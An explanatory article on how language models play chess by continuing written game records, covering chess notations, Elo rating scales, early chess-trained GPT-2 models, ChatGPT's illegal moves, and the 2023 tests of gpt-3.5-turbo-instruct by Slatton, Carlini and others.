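# Chess played by language models through game-notation completion

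## Chess notation, ratings and two ways of calling a language model

In chess by game-notation completion, a language model plays by continuing the written record of a game. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. A person writes out the moves so far in the notation chess players use to record games, and the first move in the model's continuation counts as its move. The model gets no picture of the board and no statement of the rules.

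Researchers began training small models on chess records in 2020, but the subject drew wide attention only in September 2023, when OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Internet users soon found that it could play chess, and testers estimated its strength at about 1,800 Elo, roughly that of a good club player. GPT-4 was stronger at most other things, but Carlini (2023) reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that it could not get through a full game against him without a few illegal moves, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct beat him. To explain the difference, we need to know what text each model received and what an Elo rating measures.

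### One position, written four ways

In the opening 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, each side advances the pawn in front of its king two squares, and White then brings out a knight. It is now Black's turn.

PGN (Portable Game Notation) is the standard text format for a whole game. Readers of an internet newsgroup drew it up so that chess programs could exchange games, and rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994) divides a game into two parts. First comes a header of "tag pairs" for the event, the players, the result and so on, and then come the numbered moves. Carlini's prompts (a prompt is the text that goes to the model) opened with such a header. Cut down to the players' names, and followed by the moves of the example, it looks like this:

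```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

The header is fictional, since neither Kasparov nor Carlsen is playing. Carlini's full version also listed ratings of 2900 and 2800 for the two men and gave the result as a draw, although the game had barely begun and the standard prescribes an asterisk for a game in progress. Carlini thought the names and ratings made little difference, but he ran no comparison.

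The moves are in SAN (standard algebraic notation), which gives a letter for the piece, or none for a pawn, and then the square it lands on. An "x" marks a capture, a plus sign marks check, and O-O and O-O-O stand for castling on the king's side and the queen's side. SAN normally leaves out the square a piece came from. If White has knights on c3 and g1 that could both go to e2, the move needs an extra letter, Nce2 or Nge2. But if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight against the king on e1, that knight cannot legally move. *PGN Reference*, a copy of the standard, explains that the correct text is then plain Ne2. Writing correct SAN therefore requires taking account of the whole position, including pins, but a PGN file never records the position, so a reader has to replay the game from the first move to get it.

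FEN (Forsyth-Edwards Notation) has the opposite strengths. It fits one position on one line:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The long first field lists the board row by row from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The other fields give the side to move (b for Black), the remaining castling rights, the square for a possible en passant capture (none here), the number of half-moves (one player's turn each) since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. FEN does not record the players or the earlier moves, so it cannot show whether the position has occurred before, which matters for draws by repetition. The missing moves were also a problem for Carlini, because his model played well only with full game text, and the puzzle database of Lichess, a free chess site, stores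 positions as FEN. He had to match puzzles to the games they came from and extract the PGN.

Chess engines, the specialised programs that calculate moves by search, use a third kind of text. Meyer-Kahlen, in *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, describes a protocol that he designed with Rudolf Huber for traffic between an engine and the program that displays the board. In it the example reads:

```
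position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3
```

A UCI move gives the start and end squares, plus a letter if a pawn promotes, as in e7e8q. Castling is written as the king's move, e1g1. A move such as g1f3 is unambiguous without the board, but it omits the name of the piece and any sign of a capture or check. There is also no header with players, ratings or result, though the line above does keep the move history. Many tests of language models borrow only the move format.

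The last form is a conversation. Typically, a system message contains standing instructions for the model to play Black and reply with a single move. A user message then contains "e4", an assistant message contains the model's answer "e5", another user message contains "Nf3", and the model has to produce the next assistant message. These are the same three moves as in the PGN, but the header and move numbers are gone and markers showing who sent each message separate the moves, so the text doesn't look like the games in chess databases.

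A chat test can give the model the current position instead of passing it the moves one at a time. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) put the instructions in the system message. The user message contains the FEN, the side to move and a list of all legal moves, but not the earlier moves of the game. The model must answer in JSON, a format for structured data. "Playing chess through a chat interface" therefore covers several quite different tasks.

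### From predicting text to making moves

A language model handles text in chunks called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single symbols. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. A move such as Nf3 may be split into more than one token.

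To get a game of chess out of this, a tester writes a small script around the model that runs a second loop:

1. Add the opponent's latest move to the game record.
2. Send the entire record to the model and request a few more tokens.
3. Cut the first move out of whatever text comes back.
4. Check that move against the rules of chess.
5. If it is legal, add it to the record, pass it to the opponent, and start again.

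Step 3 is necessary because the model continues the text without regard to whose turn it is. After 2. Nf3 it might well return "Nc6 3. Bb5 a6", a reply for Black followed by a move for each side, and the script keeps only Nc6. Step 2 sends everything because the model stores nothing between requests. At move 30, it has to compute any information about the position again from the text of the first 30 moves.

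Small details of the prompt's text can cause errors in the loop. One of Carlini's opponents castled on the king's side when castling on either side was possible. The script sent a record ending in "30. O-O" and the model returned "-O", which changed the opponent's move to castling on the queen's side. Adding a space after every move would prevent this, but tokenizers, which split text into tokens, generally attach a space to the front of the following word, so a prompt that ends in a space is unusual. Carlini added the space only in that case.

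The rule check in step 4 is routine because free software does it. The python-chess library, for example, lists the illegal and ambiguous moves it finds in a game file (python-chess, *PGN parsing and writing*). Testers differ in how they treat an illegal move. Carlini counted it as a failure when he gave his model puzzles. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models play through a conversation with software tools, allows three attempts at each turn of the conversation and ten turns for each move, after which the model loses the game.

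An illegal-move rate is ambiguous unless the tester says whether it is counted per move or per game. If a model proposes an illegal move one time in a hundred, and errors are independent, about 33% of its games will contain one within 40 moves, so the same model could be reported as 1% or 33% illegal. Bad formatting can also make an answer count as illegal. Lesort and colleagues give their models the full list of legal moves, and one model still returned an illegal answer about 9% of the time, which they suggest may be due to bad formatting.

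### Base models, instruction-tuned models and chat models

The loop above needs a model that continues a game record, but companies do not train all their models to continue text.

Every model of this kind begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token across a huge body of documents. It can complete a half-written recipe, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because some documents are lists of questions. Developers turn it into a more useful, instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on people's judgements of which response is better. A chat model has had similar training for conversations with many turns, in which markers separate the speakers.

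A customer can call a language model through a completion interface or a chat interface. With a completion interface, the model continues the customer's text exactly as sent. With a chat interface, the provider's software wraps the customer's messages in markers, and the model continues the resulting transcript. The model predicts tokens in both cases, but a customer using the chat interface cannot end the text partway through a line of chess moves and have the model continue from there, because the provider's markers always come in between.

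People most often confuse the two distinctions when discussing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI offered it through the completion interface, as one would a base model, so discussions sometimes treat it as one. But it is instruction-tuned, as its name indicates and as Carlini notes, so its good chess is not an example of what a model does before any tuning. Comparing it with GPT-4, which OpenAI sold to the public only through the chat interface, changes the underlying model, the kind of tuning and the form of the prompt at once, so we cannot tell from a gap between the two which of these is responsible.

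### What an Elo rating measures

An Elo rating is a number from which one can predict results. Count a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated R_opponent should then score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

points per game. Equal ratings give 0.5. To rate a newcomer, a tester runs the formula backwards. Say a language model scores 25% against an opponent rated 2000. For E to equal 0.25, the power of ten in the formula must equal 3, so the opponent's rating exceeds the model's by 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. The model's estimated rating is about 1,809.

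With several opponents of different strengths, the tester finds the value of R at which the total expected score equals the total actual score, as Kolasani and colleagues do. They also give a formula for the uncertainty. For the example above, it gives a 95% interval of about ±144 points after 30 games, the number they play at each engine setting, and about ±25 points after 1,000. The choice of opponent matters because a model that loses every game has no finite estimate, since any rating low enough fits the results.

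The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every rating would not change any prediction. Someone therefore has to fix a reference point. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, this means that ratings from groups with different reference points are not comparable. Ratings also depend on the conditions of play, above all the time limit.

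Many separate groups of players have their own ratings. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people on tournament games played in person. Lichess and the much larger chess.com rate their members on online games, and Lichess uses a different system, Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Engines have their own rating lists, which also disagree with each other. In a forum discussion of two lists from CCRL, a group that rates engines, one participant noted that the same version of Stockfish was rated almost 3,800 for blitz (fast) games and 3,600 for slower ones, and concluded that one figure must be wrong. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, replied that the lists cover two unconnected pools of players and that each is accurate within its own pool. Pohl (2026), who keeps another list, calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, so that nobody mistakes them for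 human ratings. Comparing the strongest engines directly with people is almost impossible, because a human would have to play Stockfish until he had at least a handful of draws and wins.

Lichess rates each puzzle roughly by how often people solve it. Lesort and colleagues warn against treating the rating of the puzzles a model solves as the model's playing rating.

Because human opponents are slow, testers mostly play language models against an engine at reduced strength. The engine's strength must then be estimated too. According to a post in the forum thread *How strong are the stockfish levels?*, the engine on Lichess finds its four best moves, adds to each move's score a random amount that depends on the skill setting, and plays the move with the highest resulting score. It also searches less deeply at the lower levels. According to the post, level 5 is rated about 1,500 and level 6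 about 1,900, but the figures for the lowest three levels may be made up.

Stockfish also has an official option, UCI_Elo, which lets the user request a particular rating. Joost VandeVondele's note on the change that introduced it, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), describes how he derived those ratings from a tournament among copies of the engine at different settings and two weaker engines. Each player had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, and he fixed the rating of one of the weaker engines, goldfish, at 2000. Most settings performed close to their requested ratings, with error margins of roughly 25 to 52 points, though the copies set to 2471 and 2562 both played a little over 40 points too strongly. He acknowledged a larger weakness in how these ratings relate to outside scales, since the two weaker engines finished 200 points apart in his tournament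 but were 300 apart on the CCRL list. The developers have since revised the option, and according to the release note for Stockfish 16 (2023), it "has been calibrated". Even so, a tester who gives the engine a tenth of a second per move is not using the conditions of VandeVondele's tournament, and the engine may not play at the requested rating.

Kolasani and colleagues used a different engine, Komodo's Dragon 1. They take its lowest setting to be about 250 on the chess.com scale, with each step up adding 125 points. Their ratings are therefore anchored to human players on chess.com, while ratings from the 2019 form of UCI_Elo are anchored to the engine Goldfish. A model could get 1,000 on one test and 1,300 on the other while playing exactly the same chess.

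## 2020 to summer 2023: early chess models and the verdict that chatbots cannot play

The first people to train language models on chess records wanted to find out whether a program that only predicts text could produce sensible moves at all. They did not test the models carefully enough to rate them on any of these scales.

### Models trained on chess records

The Slate Star Codex post *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) made an early attempt widely known. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, had asked the writer Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could learn chess from written games. Branwen passed the idea to his collaborator Shawn Presser, who had a working version within a week. Presser took the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on more than three million games between players rated over 2000.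 Each game was a single line of text giving the result, both ratings and then the moves. When the model played Black, Presser began the text with a win for Black and two high ratings to make strong moves more likely to follow. Carlini's fictional header of 2023 used high ratings in much the same way.

Alexander, who says he plays chess once every couple of years, beat the model by checkmate on move 26. His opening happened to resemble the Indian Game, a standard opening, and the model gave standard replies. On move 13 it moved its queen to a5, where a black queen often gives check along the diagonal to a white king on e1. But Alexander had already castled and his queen was on e1, so he took the model's queen. In the comments, a stronger player reported checkmating the model in 29 moves and expected it to collapse quickly outside the common openings.

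Branwen's explanation was that the model saw only the moves and had to work out the position from the whole history every time, which is very difficult. He suggested rewriting the training games as pairs of position and move. One of the blog's readers suggested instead that, because the model was predicting how the game would continue, an opponent's blunder might lead it to continue the game as one between two bad players. Losing track of the position should lead to illegal moves as well as bad ones, whereas imitating a weak player should lead to bad moves that are still legal. Presser's games can't be used to distinguish the two explanations because, according to *The Chess Transformer* (2020) by Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, his program filtered out invalid moves, so nobody playing against it saw how often the model proposed one.

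Noever and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, for about 30,000 steps on what they report as 2.8 million PGN games, most of them from an archive of players rated above 2000. The model then wrote whole games by itself, playing both sides. These resembled real games in some ways. They averaged 67 half-moves, against 73 in one of the training archives, and the player with the higher rating in the header won 70.9% of the time. The paper also mentions a rating of 2,637, but the model seems to have written that number in its game headers, so it doesn't measure how well the model played.

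The legality figures are hard to interpret. Noever and colleagues give a figure of 10% for illegal moves but don't say whether they mean 10% of moves or 10% of games. Elsewhere they report that 2–8% of the roughly 1,000 games in each run were unusable.

Noever and colleagues print a sample game that begins with eight good moves by each side in the Najdorf variation of the Sicilian Defence, a very popular opening. White's ninth move, Rxe6+, looks like ordinary notation, but neither white rook can make it. On move 14 a white rook captures on g1, where White's own king is standing. When people played the model live, a filter built on python-chess removed its illegal moves, and they found its play strong early on and weaker later.

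Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, measured legality much more carefully. They took the design of the smallest GPT-2 but trained it from scratch, so their model had never seen any English. Its training data was 200,000 games, written as UCI moves and divided so that each square was one token. They chose UCI moves because this allowed them to question the model without any extra machinery. Suppose the record reads

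```
e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1
```

The last entry gives only the move's starting square, f1, which holds a white bishop. The model's next token has to be the square the bishop moves to. If the model predicts g1, it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1, because a bishop cannot move from there to g1. If it predicts g2, it may have failed to track the white pawn on that square.

They asked 1,000 such questions, each about a game the model had not seen in training, at a point 51 to 100 half-moves in (roughly moves 26 to 50). The model's first choice was a legal square 97.7% of the time and the square actually played 52.0% of the time. Choosing at random among the legal squares would have matched the real move about 20% of the time. When they asked about some other piece that could have moved, the first choice was legal 91.9% of the time. They think the drop is partly because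 real games contain sensible moves, and some of these pieces had no sensible move to make.

With 15,000 training games instead of 200,000, only 74.0% of the model's answers were legal, and with 50,000 the share was 92.9%. Between 15,000 and 200,000 games, the number of answers out of 1,000 that were impossible for the type of piece on the starting square fell from 168 to one. Moves through another piece fell more slowly, from 48 to 10, as did moves that left the player's own king in check, from 40 to 12. To avoid these two errors, a model has to know where several pieces are at once. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version that could look back only 50 tokens. With 50,000 training games, its share of legal answers dropped from 92.9% to 86.0%, so the original model was using moves from much earlier in the game.

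These results come from deep in the game, where the two GPT-2 projects had seen play get worse, so a model's moves need not become mostly illegal after the opening. But the test was easier than playing, because the tester chose which piece to move, always picked one that had a legal move, and left out pawns. Even if only 2.3% of its moves were illegal, a model would have about a 44% chance of making at least one illegal move between moves 26 and 50, if errors are independent. Toshniwal and colleagues did not try to measure how strong the model was.

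### ChatGPT's illegal moves

These models had learned almost entirely from chess records, or had at least gone through heavy extra training on them. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general chatbot, in November 2022, and people tried to play chess with it almost immediately.

In February 2023 a Reddit user had ChatGPT play Stockfish. Kotaku's *AI Enters Chess Battle, Cheats, Still Loses Badly* (2023) described a "cheating spree" that ended in defeat. The Reddit user thought ChatGPT lacked enough context on chess to know the state of the board. Levy Rozman, who makes popular YouTube chess videos as GothamChess, showed his audience a game between ChatGPT and Stockfish. Fischer's *Surprising* (2023), an article for the chess news site ChessBase, described it as a game that ChatGPT had "allegedly" played and noted its never-before-seen manoeuvres. In another video that month, transcribed in GoTranscript's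 *AI Chess Showdown*, Rozman called ChatGPT's earlier attempt "a catastrophe" and compared it to a game against a three-year-old relative who bends all the rules.

In the MetaFilter thread *We're an empire now* (flabdablet, 2023), which links to one of Rozman's videos, a commenter quoted part of the conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had moved a rook to g8, where its own king stood. When the person pointed this out, it apologised and offered to play something else. The quoted lines are short chat messages, each with one move or a remark about it, so ChatGPT seems to have been playing in ordinary conversation. These games were entertainment, and nobody was counting errors or trying different prompts. But they show that when people played ChatGPT in the obvious way, it often made moves that a beginner would know were illegal.

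More systematic testers came to similar conclusions. *Debunking the Chessboard*, a later blog post about OpenAI's models and chess, describes its author's earlier experiments, in which GPT-3, the predecessor of the ChatGPT models, proposed many illegal moves. In the summer of 2023, ChatGPT running GPT-4 lost to Chessman Elite, a 1990s chess computer playing on a beginner setting that made it answer instantly. In a project for a Stanford course, Jiang called pretrained language models "poor game-playing agents". Jiang fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on chess tasks, and it compared favourably at producing moves with ChatGPT prompted with a few examples.

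*ChessGPT* (2023), a paper about models trained on chess games and writing about chess, tested the Reddit user's explanation more directly. Each model received a list of moves and had to write the resulting position as FEN. Two general-purpose models used for comparison always scored below 10% for similarity to the correct answer, while the chess-trained models did well. The low scores are limited evidence about whether the general models could choose a legal move, because writing FEN is a separate skill that a model could lack simply because it has seen few examples.

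### Longer games on LessWrong

Some evidence on the other side appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Harth (2023) posted *A chess game against GPT-4*, in which he played White. GPT-4 lost a bishop for nothing on move 13, but the first 30 recorded moves by each side are legal. Harth then gave check, and GPT-4 proposed capturing a pawn with its king, although a bishop protected that pawn. When Harth asked for a correction, GPT-4 gave two more illegal moves, one of them onto a square occupied by its own pawn. The position had only one legal move. Harth still thought GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5.

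In *A chess game against GPT-4*, the model commented on the moves as it played, and its comments went wrong before its moves did. One reader replied that GPT-3.5 could play legally for longer if told to give its moves without explanations. Another reader had written a script to play a model against Stockfish and had run hundreds of games, mostly at Stockfish's lowest setting. The replies suggest that the model was GPT-3.5. Each turn, the script started a new conversation and gave the model its colour and the PGN so far. PGN alone worked better than FEN or a combination of the two. Even so, the model finished only about one game in 40 before making too many illegal attempts. When the script listed the legal moves after a failed attempt, the model finished about one game in ten and won about half of those. The reader rated its play at 1,300 to 1,400 until the late middlegame and much worse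 after that.

A third participant was surprised by the low completion rate, having never had to abandon a game. This person played by hand and had the model repeat the whole game record before each move, trying again if it got the record wrong. With GPT-3.5, the participant also falsely told the model in the prompt that it could consult Stockfish. With instructions like these, the model could play reasonable full games, which it could not do when the players only exchanged single moves. But the participant was also helping the model by checking the record, which the other tester's script did not do.

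In the summer of 2023 another LessWrong post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, made the strongest case that the prompt was to blame. Its author used a special opening prompt, then sent GPT-3.5 the entire game record with every message. GPT-3.5 checkmated the author on move 19 of a game with a deliberately bizarre opening, and checkmated Lichess's Stockfish level 1 on move 22. Against level 2 it was ahead by two queens and a rook when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. Against level 3 it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20. Asking again did not help in either case.

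The author then tried a normal conversational prompt. GPT-3.5 failed to produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The author guessed that a complete record looks more like the chess games in the training data, which people don't usually split between the two sides of a conversation. The opponents were weak, and the author put their ratings very approximately at 850 to 1,050. More seriously, there were only four games with the special prompt and two without it. The special prompt also changed both the instructions and whether the model received the whole record, so we can't say which of the two helped.

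GPT-4 fit the pattern less well. It checkmated the author in 24 moves in an ordinary conversation without the special prompt, though it did not identify the final move as mate. The author showed every GPT-3.5 game but only a selection of the GPT-4 games, which was meant to be representative.

Another tester, by contrast, got better results from GPT-3.5 than from GPT-4. The tester gave GPT-3.5 the full list of moves on each turn and played 19 games with it on chess.com, counting any illegal move as a resignation. GPT-3.5 won 11, lost 6 and drew 2, finishing with a rating of 1,402. GPT-4 made many illegal moves in two games with the same tester. With so few games and such different prompts, it was hard to tell which model was better at chess.

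### Slatton's test and the figure of 1800

In early September 2023 Grant Slatton (2023) announced that GPT-4 could not play chess. He had hoped to build a bot with a rating of about 1,000. His detailed prompts described the board, so that GPT-4 did not have to work out the position from the moves, and asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking step by step before it answers. GPT-4 still lost badly to an engine searching to depth 1, which roughly means that the engine compares the positions after each of its own possible moves and barely considers its opponent's replies.

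This was a reasonable test of whether the model's problem was keeping track of the board, and the help made no visible difference. But the test relied on the assumption that more explanation and reasoning would help a language model play. In the LessWrong games, GPT-3.5 had done better with the game record and without commentary, which suggested otherwise. Each of Slatton's additions made the text less like a chess game in a database. One person who replied to him advised him to drop the board descriptions and reasoning and "stay close to a pure list of moves".

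A claim from inside OpenAI seemed to contradict him. In August 2023 Boris Power, who worked there, answered a question on Twitter from François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher. Power wrote that he didn't think anything had been published and that "ELO is around 1800". He didn't name a model. Slatton took him to mean GPT-4 and later wrote that he believed the claim. Slatton thought the chat models had lost an ability that the base and instruction-tuned models still had. If that is right, Power was probably talking about a version of GPT-4 that the public could not use, but this is Slatton's interpretation. Power didn't give the opponents, the number of games or the prompt, or say which rating scale he was using.

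Everyone who tested ChatGPT or GPT-4 before September 2023 had to use a chat interface. Even the tests in the hidden-capabilities post put the game records inside a user's message. Testers had changed the prompt, the model and the amount of help, sometimes all together, but nobody had given one model the same game record through both a chat interface and a completion interface. Outsiders could not make this comparison with GPT-4. Later in September, Slatton followed the advice to use little more than a list of moves as the prompt, and tried it on a new model that OpenAI offered for plain text completion.

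## September 2023: a completion model plays from a game record

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. Shortly before midnight UTC that day, Slatton said on Twitter that it could play chess at around 1800 Elo. His prompt was a PGN game record formatted to look like a game between grandmasters, a style he credited to another user. The model played Stockfish on Lichess, and Slatton typed in Stockfish's moves by hand.

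The model beat Stockfish level 4, lost respectably to level 5, and never produced an illegal move. In one game it sacrificed material in the opening and later gave checkmate with its king and a pawn, even though it had let Stockfish promote a pawn.

The 1800 figure lies between the ratings Slatton gave for level 4 (1700) and level 5 (2000), and Boris Power of OpenAI had given the same figure in August. Slatton's ratings for the two levels are doubtful. The forum thread on the Lichess levels, discussed earlier, puts even level 5 at only about 1500, and someone who repeated the win over level 4 wrote its rating with a question mark. A few games against two engine settings also can't fix a rating to within a few hundred points. They do show that a language model could win complete, legal games against a weakened engine, whereas GPT-4 had lost badly to a depth-1 engine in Slatton's earlier test.

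He blamed the earlier failure on chat tuning, writing that it was "just the RLHF'd chat models" that could not play. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of responses. He may be right, but his two tests also differed in the model, the interface and the prompt, so they can't show that the tuning caused the failure.

He also called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct "the pure completion model", but it is instruction-tuned, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists it as the recommended replacement for the older InstructGPT models. If tuning ruined GPT-4's chess, some kinds of tuning harm chess ability much more than others.

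### The first replications

Three and a half hours after the announcement, another Twitter user posted two wins, one against level 4 in 57 moves and one against level 5 in 44. The records have a header for a game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov, both former world champions, with the model playing Anand's side. Others soon followed. One beat level 4 and published the prompts and code. Another wrote a program to play the games automatically, ran 150 against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also arrived at about 1800, with nearly all of the model's moves legal. (The next section deals with the counts of illegal moves.)

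The user who had beaten level 5 also found that the model quickly failed at Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. The model suggested an illegal move on move 2, and did so again from a few other starting positions. That would fit a model that continues every record as if the pieces had started on their usual squares, as they do in nearly all recorded games.

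This user was also struck that the model seemed to calculate several moves ahead, because it went on to suggest good moves for the opponent and good answers to them. But the model writes its moves one after another, so a sensible continuation doesn't show that the continuation influenced the choice of move. Slatton noticed that in the lost games, after the model had made a bad move, it could still predict the Stockfish move that punished it, which suggests it hadn't calculated ahead. He guessed that a tiny amount of search, presumably to check the likely replies before settling on a move, would take it above 2000, but he did not report trying this.

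Another user tried to confuse the model by giving away pieces and making awkward moves, but it made no illegal moves in that game. In the user's previous game, played normally, the model had played competitively until it made an illegal move in the late middlegame. One game of each kind is too few to conclude that odd moves help the model avoid illegal ones, but they evidently don't always make it lose track of the position.

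People following the thread also wondered how a text model had become so good at chess. One pointed out that a contributor had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier, and suggested that this was why the new model beat GPT-4. But the test's presence in the collection doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model on it, and wouldn't explain why GPT-4 hadn't benefited too. Someone else asked how much chess was in the training data, and was told that nobody outside OpenAI knew.

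In *skynet-dev*, clevcode soon published a short script that played the model against a Stockfish opponent labelled 1700, along with ParrotChess.com, a site where anyone could play against the same model in a browser. The site's name refers to "stochastic parrot", a term critics use to describe language models as stringing words together by probability without understanding.

One LessWrong commenter, who estimated his own rating in the 1900s, lost to ParrotChess more often than he won when he tried to play well. He thought it might play at a 2000 level in fast chess. When he instead chose a solid but unconventional opening and kept the position closed, the model seemed no stronger than the GPT-3.5 chat models. This is one player's impression from a few games, but it suggests that a single rating might not describe the model well.

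### Carlini's bot and the puzzles

Carlini published his post on 22 September, four days after the release. To avoid copying moves by hand, he wrote a small Python program that let chess software treat the model as an ordinary UCI engine. He then connected the program to a Lichess account that anyone could challenge. The program kept the game record, beginning with the header that listed the game as Kasparov against Carlsen, and prompted the model to continue it.

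He played a few dozen games himself, in positions he says had never occurred online, and reported no invalid moves among at least a few thousand. Legal play requires more than knowing how each piece moves. For example, a player may not castle if the king would cross an attacked square, but may castle if only the rook is under attack. He also thought the model played like a person. In a game it lost to one of his colleagues, it built a strong position and then gave up a rook on move 21 for an attack on the king that looked dangerous but failed.

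The closest Carlini came to seeing an invalid move was the castling error described earlier. He joked that the model thought his colleague should have castled on the other side. Because O-O is also the beginning of O-O-O, the record could validly continue with either Black's reply or the rest of a longer move for White. Carlini's program recorded that White's turn was over, but the model received only the text and continued it.

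For a more objective test he used tactical puzzles from Lichess's database of 3.5 million, which he expected to be especially hard for a model that doesn't look ahead. He needed the game each puzzle came from, but searching every Lichess game would have taken too long, so he indexed about 0.1% of the games and kept the several thousand puzzles that matched. The model had to find every move of the solution, with the program playing the opponent's moves in between. One wrong or invalid move counted as failure.

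Carlini plotted the model's success against puzzle ratings from 400 to 2400, but a puzzle's rating did not reliably predict whether the model would solve it. The model failed a puzzle that required only a pawn push, playing h5 instead, and Carlini commented "wat". In a puzzle rated 2600, it correctly captured a defended piece or pawn on e5 with its queen. The capture looked like a losing blunder, but it worked because the pawn that could have recaptured had to stay in place to prevent mate on the back rank.

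Lichess publishes its games, so the model may have seen some of the games behind the puzzles in training, and Carlini did not control for this. Iglesias, a FIDE Master (a title for strong tournament players), offers some reassurance in *Oracle*, which describes a program she built on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to predict a human player's next move. She tested the program on many games and found the model just as good on those played after 2021, when she says its training data ends, but she gives no source for that date.

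### Continuing a likely game

Carlini said he had no idea why the model learned to play well, but offered what he called a simplistic guess. Most games posted online are good ones, so the most likely next move is usually a good move. On this view the model continues the record the way such records usually continue, rather than trying to win, and this produces good chess as long as the record looks like a good game.

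Carlini tested the idea with a joke opening, the Bongcloud, in which White moves the king out on move 2. The move is terrible, and an opponent trying to win would develop pieces normally. The model answered 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2 with 2... Ke7, making the same mistake. Carlini's explanation is that people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious and their opponents often join in, as Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura did in a well-known game. His header may also have influenced the reply, since it listed Carlsen as a player and the result as a draw. He did not try the opening with other names.

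The LessWrong commenter who had played ParrotChess took the joke further by walking his king, as White, out to h3 between moves 2 and 6. The model walked its own king out to h6 over the same moves, then copied his knight move on move 7. On move 8 he pushed a pawn, which opened a line for his bishop to give check, and on move 9 he captured a pawn with the knight and gave checkmate. All of the model's moves were legal, including its reply to the check, so it can play very badly without breaking any rules.

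At the 2023 World Blitz Championship, Daniil Dubov and Ian Nepomniachtchi played out a prearranged draw now known as the "Dance of the Knights". After Black's 11th move, Iglesias's program Oracle predicted that White would retreat a knight to b1, and Dubov did, although the move would normally be a blunder. When Iglesias gave the program an imaginary game between the same two men beginning 1. Nc3 Nc6, its three most likely moves were Stockfish's three best. Oracle adjusts a language model's probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations to correct for the model's inability to calculate. Stockfish would not have recommended the retreat, so the prediction presumably came from the language model continuing the strange moves before it.

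Her other examples are less informative about the model. When a player attempts Scholar's Mate, a four-move trick that catches beginners, Oracle gives the correct defence a 99.5% chance if the header names Carlsen and Kasparov. If the players are "Jane" and "John", rated about 600, it gives a 29% chance to a move that allows mate. But Oracle also uses the ratings to adjust the model's probabilities, so we can't tell how much the header affected the model itself. In one position she changed only the time limit in the header, and the model's own probabilities stayed about the same. That fits Carlini's hunch that the header matters little, though a time limit is less informative than a rating.

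A model can often predict a strong player's moves without playing at that player's level. When Iglesias used the model without Stockfish's corrections and removed only its illegal moves, its top choice matched the human move 60% of the time in fast games between Carlsen and Nakamura. But about 5.5% of its choices were blunders, compared with about 2.5% of the players' moves. She attributes the higher blunder rate to a lack of calculation, which she thinks explains how such a good predictor of top players could be rated only about 1800.

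The model blundered less than players rated around 900. Iglesias points out that weak players make many different bad moves. If you asked 100 of them for a move in the same position, most might choose a bad one, but their bad moves would differ, and the most common answer could still be the best move. A program that always plays the most likely move will therefore tend to play better than the weak players it is predicting. This matters for Carlini's most interesting experiment, because a model continuing what appears to be a game between beginners need not play as badly as a beginner.

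### The same position by an unlikely route

Most chess positions can arise through many sequences of moves. Carlini took positions from real games and used the program proofgame to find another legal sequence leading to exactly the same board. The substitute sequences were absurd. In one, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away too. Carlini gave the model either the real record or the absurd one and asked it to solve the position.

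The model did only about half as well with the absurd records. A normal engine would have found the same moves in both cases, because it works from the position and uses the earlier moves for little except detecting repetitions. Carlini knew of no other chess program whose play depended this way on how a position was reached.

He suggested two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the strange moves make the record look like a game between weak players, so the model continues it with the sort of moves such players make. The other is that the model works out the position from the moves, and such an unusual sequence makes its tracking of the pieces wrong or imprecise. Branwen and one of Alexander's readers had raised much the same two possibilities about GPT-2 in 2020.

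Carlini's reported result doesn't show whether the model is confused about the position or imitating weak players, because his scoring counts legal but wrong moves and illegal moves alike as failures. A first step would be to count them separately. If the absurd records produced many more illegal moves, that would be good evidence of confusion, since even weak players rarely break the rules. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because a model that is wrong about one bishop on the far side of the board may still choose a legal but bad move. If the bad moves come from imitation, they should look like mistakes weak players make, such as capturing a plainly defended piece.

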